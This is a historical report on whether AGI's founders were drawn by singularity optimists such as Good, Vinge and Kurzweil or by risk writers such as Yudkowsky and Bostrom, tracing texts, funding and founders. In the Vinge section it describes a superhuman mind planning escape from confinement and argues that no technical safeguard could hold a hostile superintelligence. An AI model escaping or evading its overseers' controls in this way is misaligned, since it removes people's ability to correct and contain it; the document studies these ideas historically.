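# Whether AGI's builders were drawn by singularity optimists or by risk writers

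## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do practically any cognitive task a human can do. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Since around 2000, a small group of writers has warned that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. Critics argue that these warnings made the machine sound powerful enough to be worth owning, and so drew in ambitious people who went on to build what the writers feared. The usual reply is that optimists had already been promising wonderful thinking machines for decades, and anyone tempted to build one could have learned of the idea from them.

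Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, made the charge at length in a June 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres listed people who expected AGI to endanger humanity but still founded or financed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies at the centre of the dispute. Others wrote the blog posts and ran the conferences that spread interest in AGI. Torres thought it plausible that without these "doomers" there would be no race to build AGI today.

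Some people in the AI risk community agree that its writing drew people towards building AGI. Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. In October 2022 he wrote that talk of alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, had made more people "really hyped about AGI" and keen to race towards it. He and his colleague Ben Pace published the message in 2023, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka had also noticed that people worried about AGI had done a large share of the work of advancing it. He allowed that this might only mean that the community attracts clever people who are open to weird ideas, though he thought this less likely. That alternative matters because if one temperament leads people both to read about AI risk and to want to build AI, the reading may not have influenced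 their decision to build it.

Two similar complaints need different evidence. *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, claims that "the Doomsters are de facto the greatest accelerationists", but its explanation is political. It argues that talk of doomsday hands AI to the national security establishment. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), in The New Republic, is about companies selling themselves. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of AI, and the article treats the essay as a pitch to investors. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, by a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts writing as worldspiritsockpuppet, answers complaints of this second kind with a personal chronology in which people were already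 reading and arguing about AI risk before OpenAI existed. That chronology doesn't defend the writers Torres accuses, because the recruiting charge depends on warnings that came before the companies.

The plainest version of the reply to Torres is on a personal blog, trystimuli. The blogger accepts Torres's account of who was involved but objects that Torres never imagined a world without the doomers. The blogger argues that the idea of AGI would still have been widespread in that world, mostly as a good thing, and that enthusiasts would have made up much of any race to build it and had no qualms about taking more money. This argument rests on plausibility and cites no founder or investor as evidence. It is only as strong as the evidence that real people got the idea from the optimists.

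### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary by who gives them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, which makes commercial value part of the term's meaning. The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, in which machines able to design better machines would improve in a runaway sequence.

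The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict with present models. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge brought the word into use in this sense, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Fortune (2026) noted this history when Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, declared that "We are in the Singularity", a looser use of the word than Vinge's.

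Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. According to the website Globaia, the word dates from 1957 and the movement from the late 1980s. A singularitarian is someone who thinks the singularity is desirable if well guided and works to bring it about. This definition excludes some famous optimists, because anyone who expects the singularity to arrive on schedule whatever people do has no need to work for it. In June 2002 a contributor to SL4, a mailing list on transhumanism and the singularity, complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil's worldview left no room for "Singularity activism".

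In this report, optimist writing is writing whose main conclusion is that people should welcome or hasten superhuman AI. Risk writing is writing whose main conclusion is that superhuman AI endangers humanity and calls for caution. The labels apply to texts rather than authors, because one author can write both kinds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known book warning of the danger, is risk writing. His later paper, which Haggstrom discusses in *Full speed ahead*, is optimist writing because it concludes that the gains from building superintelligence promptly outweigh even a fairly large risk of total disaster.

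### The five claims in the prize message

The warnings supposedly advertised the prize message, which is the claim that AGI is possible, is within reach, and would give the world or its builder enormous benefit or power. This message breaks into five claims, and a reader can pick up any of them without the rest. The sentences in the table are invented. An optimist and a risk writer could both write the one in the second column, and would differ only in what they wrote next.

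| Claim | A sentence either could write | The optimist goes on | The risk writer goes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is possible | "The brain is a physical machine, so some other machine can do what it does." | So let us build one. | So let us study the dangers before anyone builds one. |
| AGI is near | "Children now at school will live to see it." | They may never have to grow old. | They may be the last generation. |
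| AGI would be hugely valuable | "It could do a century of medical research in a year." | Every year of delay costs lives. | With that on offer, builders will cut corners. |
| The first to build it gains most | "The first team to succeed will be too far ahead for anyone to catch." | A well-meaning team should hurry. | One team's mistake could settle everybody's future. |
| Someone will build it anyway | "If this laboratory stops, another will carry on." | Holding back achieves nothing. | Only an agreement that binds everyone would help. |

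The claim that AGI is possible was for a long time the hardest of these to get a hearing for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that pursuing AGI was "cancelable" in the company's early days and that in 2014, nine years after Kurzweil's book, the subject was far outside the mainstream (Fortune, 2025). Although optimists had already made the idea familiar, by Altman's account it could still wreck a career. The people who made AGI respectable may therefore have recruited more people than those who made it famous. The claim has since become easier to make, and by September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly invoking AGI's arrival.

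The other claims also appear in real warnings. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would, more likely than not, be able to build a better version of itself unaided. The New Republic quotes this as part of an alarm about an intelligence explosion, but an investor could read it as a forecast of when the technology will arrive. The Bostrom paper that Haggstrom discusses notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies, a figure that would also support an optimist's case for AGI's value. On the claim about being first, Longview Investigations' *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2017 email to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Within a few lines, Sutskever wrote that the world was not prepared for the changes coming and set out a plan to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware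 advantage".

According to Torres, many doomers justified taking part to themselves by reasoning that someone would build AGI anyway, so careful people had better do it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the same claim as a "veneer of inevitability" that also gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Kurzweil's confidence in his schedule is the optimistic version of this claim.

Danger, which is not one of the five, can push a reader in either direction. Someone who accepts the danger along with the whole prize message has a motive to build AGI before somebody careless does, which optimist writing does not supply. Someone who accepts the danger but doubts that AGI is inevitable has a good reason to stay away. Habryka saw plenty of racing and little hesitation, but a programmer who read a warning and chose another career would never have turned up at his office in Berkeley, so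 he probably underestimates how many people the warnings put off.

### What a text can change

A text has a recruiting effect if it changes whether, when or how someone builds or funds AGI. It can change which field a person chooses, where an investor puts money, or whether someone founds a laboratory at a given time. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others.

People usually choose a field early, and the choice takes years to matter. A book can give someone an ambition long before they have a chance to act on it. A student who reads Kurzweil at sixteen and later takes up machine learning may never start a company, or may start one for reasons unconnected with Kurzweil.

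Funding is better documented. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a question posted to the AI risk community, lists seed investments in DeepMind by Musk and by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regards AGI as the biggest risk of the century. It also lists a $30 million grant to OpenAI from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and $500 million for Anthropic from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. These sums show that worried people funded AGI laboratories, but not that they did so because they were worried. An investor can fear AGI and still put money into a company for the return, to be close to the work, or because a friend founded it. Whether someone else would have supplied the money also depends on the laboratory, since one with a famous team has many more potential investors than one with no product and an unfashionable aim.

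Founding a lab depends mostly on timing and on who meets whom. The same list includes a 2015 conference that Musk attended before he co-founded OpenAI, and the Singularity Summit, an annual meeting where DeepMind's founders pitched to Peter Thiel, who became their biggest early investor. Torres relies heavily on the Summit. But a founder can meet an investor at a conference whether the talks are hopeful or frightening, so the Summit is better evidence that the organisers' network was useful than that their warnings had an effect.

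### Four rival answers

One answer is that optimist writing drew most of AGI's builders. If so, we would expect founders to have taken AGI seriously because of a hopeful book or talk, and to have decided to build it before they came across any warning. Torres's answer in Salon is that risk writers drew most of them. In that case, we would expect founders and funders to trace their serious interest to a warning, or to have given the danger as their reason for starting.

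Another answer is that there were never two separate literatures to compare. Torres has also argued this, in a 2024 paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. According to Globaia's summary, the paper traces the pursuit of AGI to seven ideologies with shared founders and funders. *Timeline of AI safety* gives the idea some support for the early years, when work on AI safety was closely tied to transhumanism, and dates the separation to the period after 2013. If the optimists and the worriers were the same people at the same meetings, the question of which group recruited a founder in 2010 may rest on a distinction that the founder never made.

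The remaining answer is that neither literature mattered much. Builders could have been drawn by the thinking machines they met in films and novels as children, by a computer's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997, or by neural network research itself, which was interesting and offered a way to make money. Evidence for this answer would be builders who came to AGI without any visible influence from Kurzweil or the people who warned against him. Even then, the writers might have affected which companies exist and who runs them.

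The answer could differ by outcome. Optimist writing could have filled the field with people who wanted AGI, and risk writing could have persuaded a few of them that it was time to found a laboratory.

### Three questions for each case

A first exposure is the earliest text, talk or person from which someone took the idea of AGI seriously. Merely having seen a film about an intelligent robot doesn't count, since nearly everyone has. The order of events can rule out some causes, because a warning that someone read after committing to AGI cannot have produced the commitment. Order cannot establish a cause, though, since someone may read a book and do nothing about it for ten years, until something else prompts their interest.

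What people said at the time is stronger evidence than founders' later accounts, which are plentiful and convenient for the founders. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the risk writers, "got many of us interested in AGI" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). But he wrote this seven years after OpenAI's founding and, on Torres's reading, partly as a taunt. Sutskever's 2017 email is better evidence of what he wanted in 2017, since he had no reason to tidy up the story for historians. Even at the time, a writer may have given the reason most likely to persuade the recipient, so letters to investors warrant more suspicion than diaries.

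The counterfactual question is what would probably have happened without the text or the writer, and an answer is easier to assert than to support. Habryka wrote that it felt as though his community had had a "quite large" effect on when AGI would arrive, but he didn't put a number on it. The trystimuli blogger left open whether a world without the doomers would have had an AGI race by 2024. Narrower questions are easier to argue about, such as whether a particular founder would have gone into another field, whether another investor would have covered the round, or whether someone else would have opened a similar laboratory two years later. If someone else would have opened that laboratory, Torres is right that the warnings sped things up, by about two years, and anyone who replies that the race would have happened anyway is also right.

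## What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil promised and what they warned of

If optimists were promoting AGI before anyone warned about it, that promotion should be easy to find in the writing of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. All three expected superhuman machines within a few decades, but they agreed much less about whether to welcome them, and only Kurzweil stayed optimistic.

### Good's case for building early

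Good was a British statistician who broke German ciphers with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and helped build and run some of the earliest electronic computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with about the strongest case for AGI that anyone could make: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

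Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, roughly what we now call a superintelligence, would lead to an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any human. Since humans designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Human intelligence would soon fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again because the machines would do it for them.

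Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but these steps establish only that the machine could improve on itself, not by how much. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which stays below 2 however many redesigns follow. A runaway needs gains that shrink more slowly than that, if at all, and Good gives no reason in his famous paragraph to expect them.

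Good also made an economic argument. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, quotes his answer to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said that nobody should bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not pay, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. The passage includes no calculation to support that figure. Still, this is the closest Good's writing on the subject comes to an investor's pitch, because it would mean that anyone who had paid for the ordinary machine could have the ultraintelligent one for the same amount again.

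Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, within 35 years of the paper's publication, and that it would transform society in an "unimaginable" way. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells produce thought, which together could have given a young scientist a research programme.

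According to Barrat, Good thought that only better thinking could save humanity from problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Barrat connects this to Bletchley Park, where computing machines had already helped to defeat one mortal threat. The connection is plausible, but President Kennedy's assassination, which Barrat lists among the events that led up to the idea, came too late. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good wrote that he based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and completed the first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy died.

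By this report's definition, Good's 1965 paper is optimist writing because it urges people to build the machine soon. But Good urged haste because he feared dangers such as nuclear weapons and thought the machine would save humanity from them. An engineer who believed the paper's opening sentence would have felt much the same pressure that Torres blames on the doomers, to build quickly or risk everybody's death.

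### The missing half of Good's sentence

In his most quoted sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As a safety plan this is close to circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, and they could trust the answer only if the machine were already cooperative. But Good meant the condition seriously. In the fuller text that flyingpenguin gives, he next remarks that people outside science fiction seldom make this point, and adds that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously.

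Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out both this condition and the paper's opening sentence, and examples are easy to find. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, stops the quotation before the condition, although he is a sceptic with no interest in selling the idea. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) and organism.earth's collection of Good's sayings, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, cut it at the same place. The most surprising case is the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI exists largely because of concern about whether anyone could keep such a machine under control, yet its introduction to the subject omits the clause in which Good expressed the same concern.

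Without its condition, Good's paragraph promises a machine that outthinks everyone and ends the need for invention, and it mentions no danger. Optimists and risk writers both passed it on in this form. *Data Science at the Singularity* remarks that Good's "charismatic and compelling" wording explains why Kurzweil took it up and how it might have inspired "AI Doom" threads as well. Walsh likewise notes that optimists and pessimists about AI both appeal to the singularity. Knowing that someone met the idea through this paragraph therefore does not settle whether optimists or risk writers recruited them.

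Good had stated the danger more bluntly in a technical lecture for IBM, six years before the paper that made the intelligence explosion famous. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) described a machine good enough to design a better machine, and already used the word "explosion" for what would follow. People would no longer have to work, and whether the result was Utopia or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, which is the problem that later writers called alignment. The lecture also shows that Barrat dates the idea too late, since he has it emerge from the talks of 1962.

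Good's other early worries were milder. In a 1962 book chapter, which Barrat also quotes, he expected overpopulation once machines had eliminated disease, and unemployment once they had designed efficient robots. He thought the machines would have to give political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had caused. In the 1965 paper, he predicted that people would fear, respect and perhaps even love the machines.

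### Good's change of mind

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it only after Good's death, when Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of thirty years, gave him a copy. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, attributed it to the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

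Barrat, who had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, calls his 1998 view a U-turn. Good did reverse his advice, since someone who expects the machine to cause extinction has no reason to want it early. His view of what could happen changed less. He had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1998 he added the belief that competition would take the choice away from humans. He closed by repeating a line from his 1965 paper, that man would probably construct the "deus ex machina" in his own image.

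The note is good evidence of what Good came to think. It can hardly have influenced AGI's early builders, because Barrat believes that only Pendleton knew of it before he did. Anyone who came across Good's work before 2013 would have found his original, optimistic claim, which was still in circulation. In 2005 Good's university, Virginia Tech, reissued three pages of the paper as a technical report, and the abstract still began with the claim that the survival of man depends on the machine.

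### Vinge's cataclysm

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's paragraph, including its condition about docility, but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paragraph, but it is less fair to Good, whose IBM lecture Vinge did not cite and may never have seen.

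Vinge gave the essay as a talk in March 1993, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter, and the essay then spread widely online. The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity* reproduces a version subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", which sounds more like a warning than a promotion.

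Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been giving the same thirty-year estimate for three decades, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, but also that large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close connection with computers, or biology might improve the human brain directly.

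Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously than Good had. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could have meant that the computers of the day were ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up.

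#### Why he thought nobody could control it

K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied by imagining a person locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, with only limited data passing between them. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, given some years of their own time, the prisoner would think of a way out. This prisoner has only a human mind running fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind as well as speed. He pointed out that running a dog's mind very fast would probably not give the dog any human insights, even after a thousand years.

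The thought experiment shows that a fast mind would have time to plan an escape, but not that it would want to. Readers supply the motive themselves when they imagine being locked up, but a machine might not share the human dislike of captivity. Good had stressed motive in his lecture, making everything depend on what aims people gave the machines.

Vinge's objection to building in safe aims was economic. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competing developers would favour the abler and more dangerous machine. This argument depends largely on how much ability is lost, and Vinge gave no estimate. If the rules reduced ability very little, or made the machine more useful to its owners, competition would not have this effect.

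Vinge applied the same reasoning to governments. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge thus set out in full the argument that someone will build it anyway, more than two decades before OpenAI existed. He did not consider a treaty with inspections, and he assumed that a ban would always leave some competitor free to carry on. In 1998 Good despaired for the same reason.

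#### Immortality and extinction in the same essay

Vinge thought life after the singularity could be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct, and he was not sure that was the most frightening possibility. Superhuman machines might keep some minds of about human ability as components that did nothing but process signals. He had been less gloomy seven years earlier, in the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where he thought it very unlikely that the singularity would make the human race simply vanish.

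Vinge made his promises near the end of the essay, where he asked what people would want if they could shape the singularity to their most extravagant hopes. They would ask to become their own successors, with kind treatment for anyone who preferred to stay as they were. There could be a golden age, and immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe could last. But Vinge saw problems even in this future. After a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop, and a mind that kept growing would end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be. He wrote that this future fits many of humanity's happiest dreams from one angle, but looks a lot like his worst case from another.

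Vinge had hoped that using computers to improve human intelligence would be a safer route than AI, and he listed such projects, from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to better computer interfaces for artists. But he came to suspect that this would create a "sinister elite", because people have evolved over millions of years to be competitive, and he thought a mind built from scratch might even be kinder.

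Vinge was not an optimist, and not quite a risk writer either. He neither urged people to hurry nor called for restraint, which he thought useless. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, though he admitted that nobody might know which choices were right. His 1993 essay contained both parts of the excuse that Torres attributes to many doomers, that AGI is inevitable and that careful people should therefore be the ones to build it. The reply to Torres is therefore partly right that this material was already in print. But the essay was about a coming cataclysm, so it is weak evidence that the earlier writing promoting AGI was cheerful.

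### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil is clearly an optimist. He became known for inventing text and speech recognition systems, and later became a researcher at Google. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the computing power of a human brain by about 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and said the world was on schedule.

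Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. His main evidence is a chart of how much computing a dollar could buy, adjusted for inflation, from 1939 to 2023, and he says rougher figures for older machines take the trend back to the 1880s. By his reckoning, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing his 2024 book as it had in 2005. That is one doubling about every sixteen months.

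This feedback differs from Good's, in which an intelligence explosion begins with the first machine that is a better designer than its makers. Kurzweil's process has been running since before the electronic computer, with people doing most of the designing, and no single machine or laboratory starts it. His law is also about the price of computing, and getting from cheap computing to a thinking machine takes a further step. Vinge, who used the same kind of trend, expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation".

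Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, which is what he means by the singularity. Tiny devices would add layers of virtual neurons to the human brain and connect it to computers elsewhere, multiplying its computing power millions of times. Vinge had written of a change "beyond any hope of control". Kurzweil agrees that present human intelligence cannot comprehend the change, but he expects people to improve their own minds fast enough to keep up. The publisher describes the book as fundamentally optimistic and presents it as a guide to living "free from the limits of biology".

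#### His passages on danger

The merger also explains why Kurzweil's argument says so little about danger. If people become the superintelligence, there is no separate machine for them to fear. But on the jacket's schedule, AI passes human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and people can connect their brains directly to it by 2045. That could leave up to fifteen years in which a superintelligence exists and most people have not merged with it, and risk writers worry about those years.

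Kurzweil was franker about danger in 2005 than his reputation suggests. *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he conceded that no purely technical strategy could protect against a hostile superhuman AI, because a greater intelligence would find its way around safeguards devised by a lesser one. Vinge held the same view of confinement. Kurzweil's remedy was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in present-day society, hoping that the machines growing out of it would share those values. He thus accepted much of the risk writers' premise but drew a calmer conclusion.

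Kurzweil's 2024 book shows more interest in the benefits of technology than in its dangers. A chapter entitled "Peril" takes up 20 of its 292 pages, while one arguing that life is getting exponentially better takes up 84. Page counts are a crude measure, though, and a short warning can still alarm someone.

#### How many people he reached

The jacket of *The Singularity is Nearer* credits Kurzweil's 1999 and 2005 books with inspiring "several major films, hundreds of books and thousands of articles". It calls several of his books bestsellers but gives no sales figures. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, says in an endorsement that few people have done as much to shape how the world thinks about AI. Another endorsement comes from Peter Diamandis, who in 2009 joined Kurzweil in starting Singularity University, a private institute for teaching entrepreneurs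 and executives about fast-moving technology. Publishers print such praise to sell books, and Diamandis was Kurzweil's business partner. Suleyman's endorsement is more interesting because of his work in AI, but he does not say that Kurzweil influenced his decision to work on AGI.

AGI's builders certainly picked up the vocabulary. Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, and in October 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. The word was common by then, so their use of it is weak evidence of where they first met the idea. Stronger evidence comes from the years before the companies existed, when two future founders, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, read Kurzweil.

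### A warning that began with Kurzweil

The best-documented early reaction to Kurzweil was the fear of Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a long essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil at a technology conference in 1998. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but in a hotel bar he heard Kurzweil, whom he respected as an inventor, argue that they were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was sure that it understated the dangers.

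One passage particularly troubled Joy. It described people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, or a small elite controlling the machines and no longer needing everyone else. Joy then discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Kurzweil had included the passage to answer it, but Joy found the scenario more persuasive than the answer.

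Joy's essay covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. He argued that all three were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products could copy themselves and a small group with the right knowledge could release them. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that giving up whole fields would deprive people of the benefits, would take a totalitarian government to enforce, and would drive the work underground.

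Joy's case is useful because he recorded what changed his mind, and who changed it, within two years. Joy, a leading computer engineer, said that Kurzweil and his writing had persuaded him that superhuman machines were possible and near. He had the skill and connections to help build them, but he asked people to stop instead. At least one reader, then, accepted Kurzweil's facts without sharing his enthusiasm. Joy's warning also exists because of the optimists, which makes it harder to treat optimist and risk writing as independent influences that happened to reach the same people.

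Joy's reaction alone cannot show how often this happened. He was already successful, and a twenty-year-old student still choosing a career might have read the same manuscript and gone to work on AGI.

### Scores on the prize message

The table gives each writer a score for each of the five claims in the prize message and for warning content. A 2 means the writer asserts the claim outright, a 1 means he hedges it or gives it a minor place, and a 0 means it plays no part in his main argument. The scores are judgements, and another reader could fairly change several by a point. They rate the content of each text, not its effect.

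| Claim | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is possible | **2.** "It is more probable than not" that someone will build the machine | **2.** Expects it, though "maybe it won't happen at all" | **2.** Treats the singularity as the result of measurable trends |
| AGI is near | **2.** "within the twentieth century" | **2.** Would be surprised "before 2005 or after 2030" | **2.** Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity "around 2045" |
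| AGI would be hugely valuable | **2.** "The survival of man depends" on it | **1.** "Immortality" and "a golden age", but only if the most extravagant hopes come true | **2.** "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us" |
| The first to build it gains most | **0.** The one who benefits is "man" | **1.** Each advance gives a "competitive advantage", but the final machine is nobody's tool | **0.** "we will merge with AI" |
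| Someone will build it anyway | **0.** Survival depends on "early construction", so people could leave it too late | **2.** "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" | **2.** "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity" |
| Warning content | **1.** The machine must be "docile enough" | **2.** "physical extinction of the human race is one possibility" | **1.** A 20-page chapter called "Peril" |

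Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all wrote that AGI was possible and fairly close, and Good and Kurzweil added that it was worth a great deal. Those claims were in print decades before DeepMind opened in 2010. The three wrote almost nothing to suggest that the first builder would gain the most. Good was thinking of the whole species and Kurzweil of everyone who merges with machines, while Vinge doubted that the winner of the race would own anything at the end of it. But the belief that the first builder gains the most gives an ambitious person a reason to start a company now instead of waiting for others to deliver the benefits, and Sutskever's 2017 plan to lock down a hardware advantage makes little sense without it. Founders who held this belief probably did not get it from these three writers, although anyone who has worked in the technology business could have picked it up without reading about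 AGI.

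## Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute: from promise to warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the two writers who did most to spread the warning about superintelligence, began as enthusiasts. They changed their advice early and in print, whereas Good changed his in old age, in a note that almost nobody saw. Some of their early writing ardently promotes superhuman AI, so it would be a mistake to classify all their work as risk writing.

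### Yudkowsky's years of haste

In *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay about his childhood, Yudkowsky (2008) named Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine, as a major influence. Pournelle was answering writers who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of food and resources. Yudkowsky learned from him to see history as a long fight between engineers and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. He grew up distrusting anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he thought they wanted applause or regulation.

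Yudkowsky first encountered the idea of the singularity in Vinge's work. In a library copy of *True Names and Other Dangers*, he read that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world "will pass beyond our understanding". By his account in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he thought first that Vinge was right and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He wrote this within a few years of the event, which makes it better evidence than most founders' stories. In the passage that converted him, Vinge claims only that prediction fails beyond a certain point, without promising benefits or threatening harm.

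A few months later, in November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced his first essay on the subject to a mailing list (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument that building a superintelligence had to be right, which he reconstructed years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It assumed that life either has a meaning or does not. If it does not, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one action to another and can be ignored. If it does, people have failed for 2,500 years to find that meaning, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them. Anyone who objects that the machine might wipe out humanity, he argued, must think either that doing so is right or that nothing is right, and either way the objection has no force.

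The cancelling step works, since a possibility under which every action scores the same cannot favour any of them. Yudkowsky later noticed that it works just as well if everything is worth a hundred. His error was in the other half of the argument, where he assumed that a machine clever enough to discover what is right would also be bound to do it. If that were true, a superintelligence could not go wrong in any way that matters, and there would be no reason to be choosy about how to build one. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described his aim from 1996 to 2000 as getting "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", by whatever methods seemed like they might work, preferably all at once.

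The documents from the time support Yudkowsky's account of the 1997 argument, though he warned that he did not trust his memory of it and could not bear to reread his old writing.

### A plan for recruiting Silicon Valley

On January 1, 2000, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software. Companies would then build an industry around it, selling AI that made other software cheaper to write and debug. He pointed out that information technology accounted for half of US capital spending, so companies would have good reason to buy this AI and improve it themselves.

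Yudkowsky's deadline for building a superintelligence came from nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. He expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could destroy humanity, and he thought a superintelligence was the best protection. He was already warning of catastrophe when he was most optimistic about AI. I. J. Good had reasoned in much the same way about nuclear weapons in 1965.

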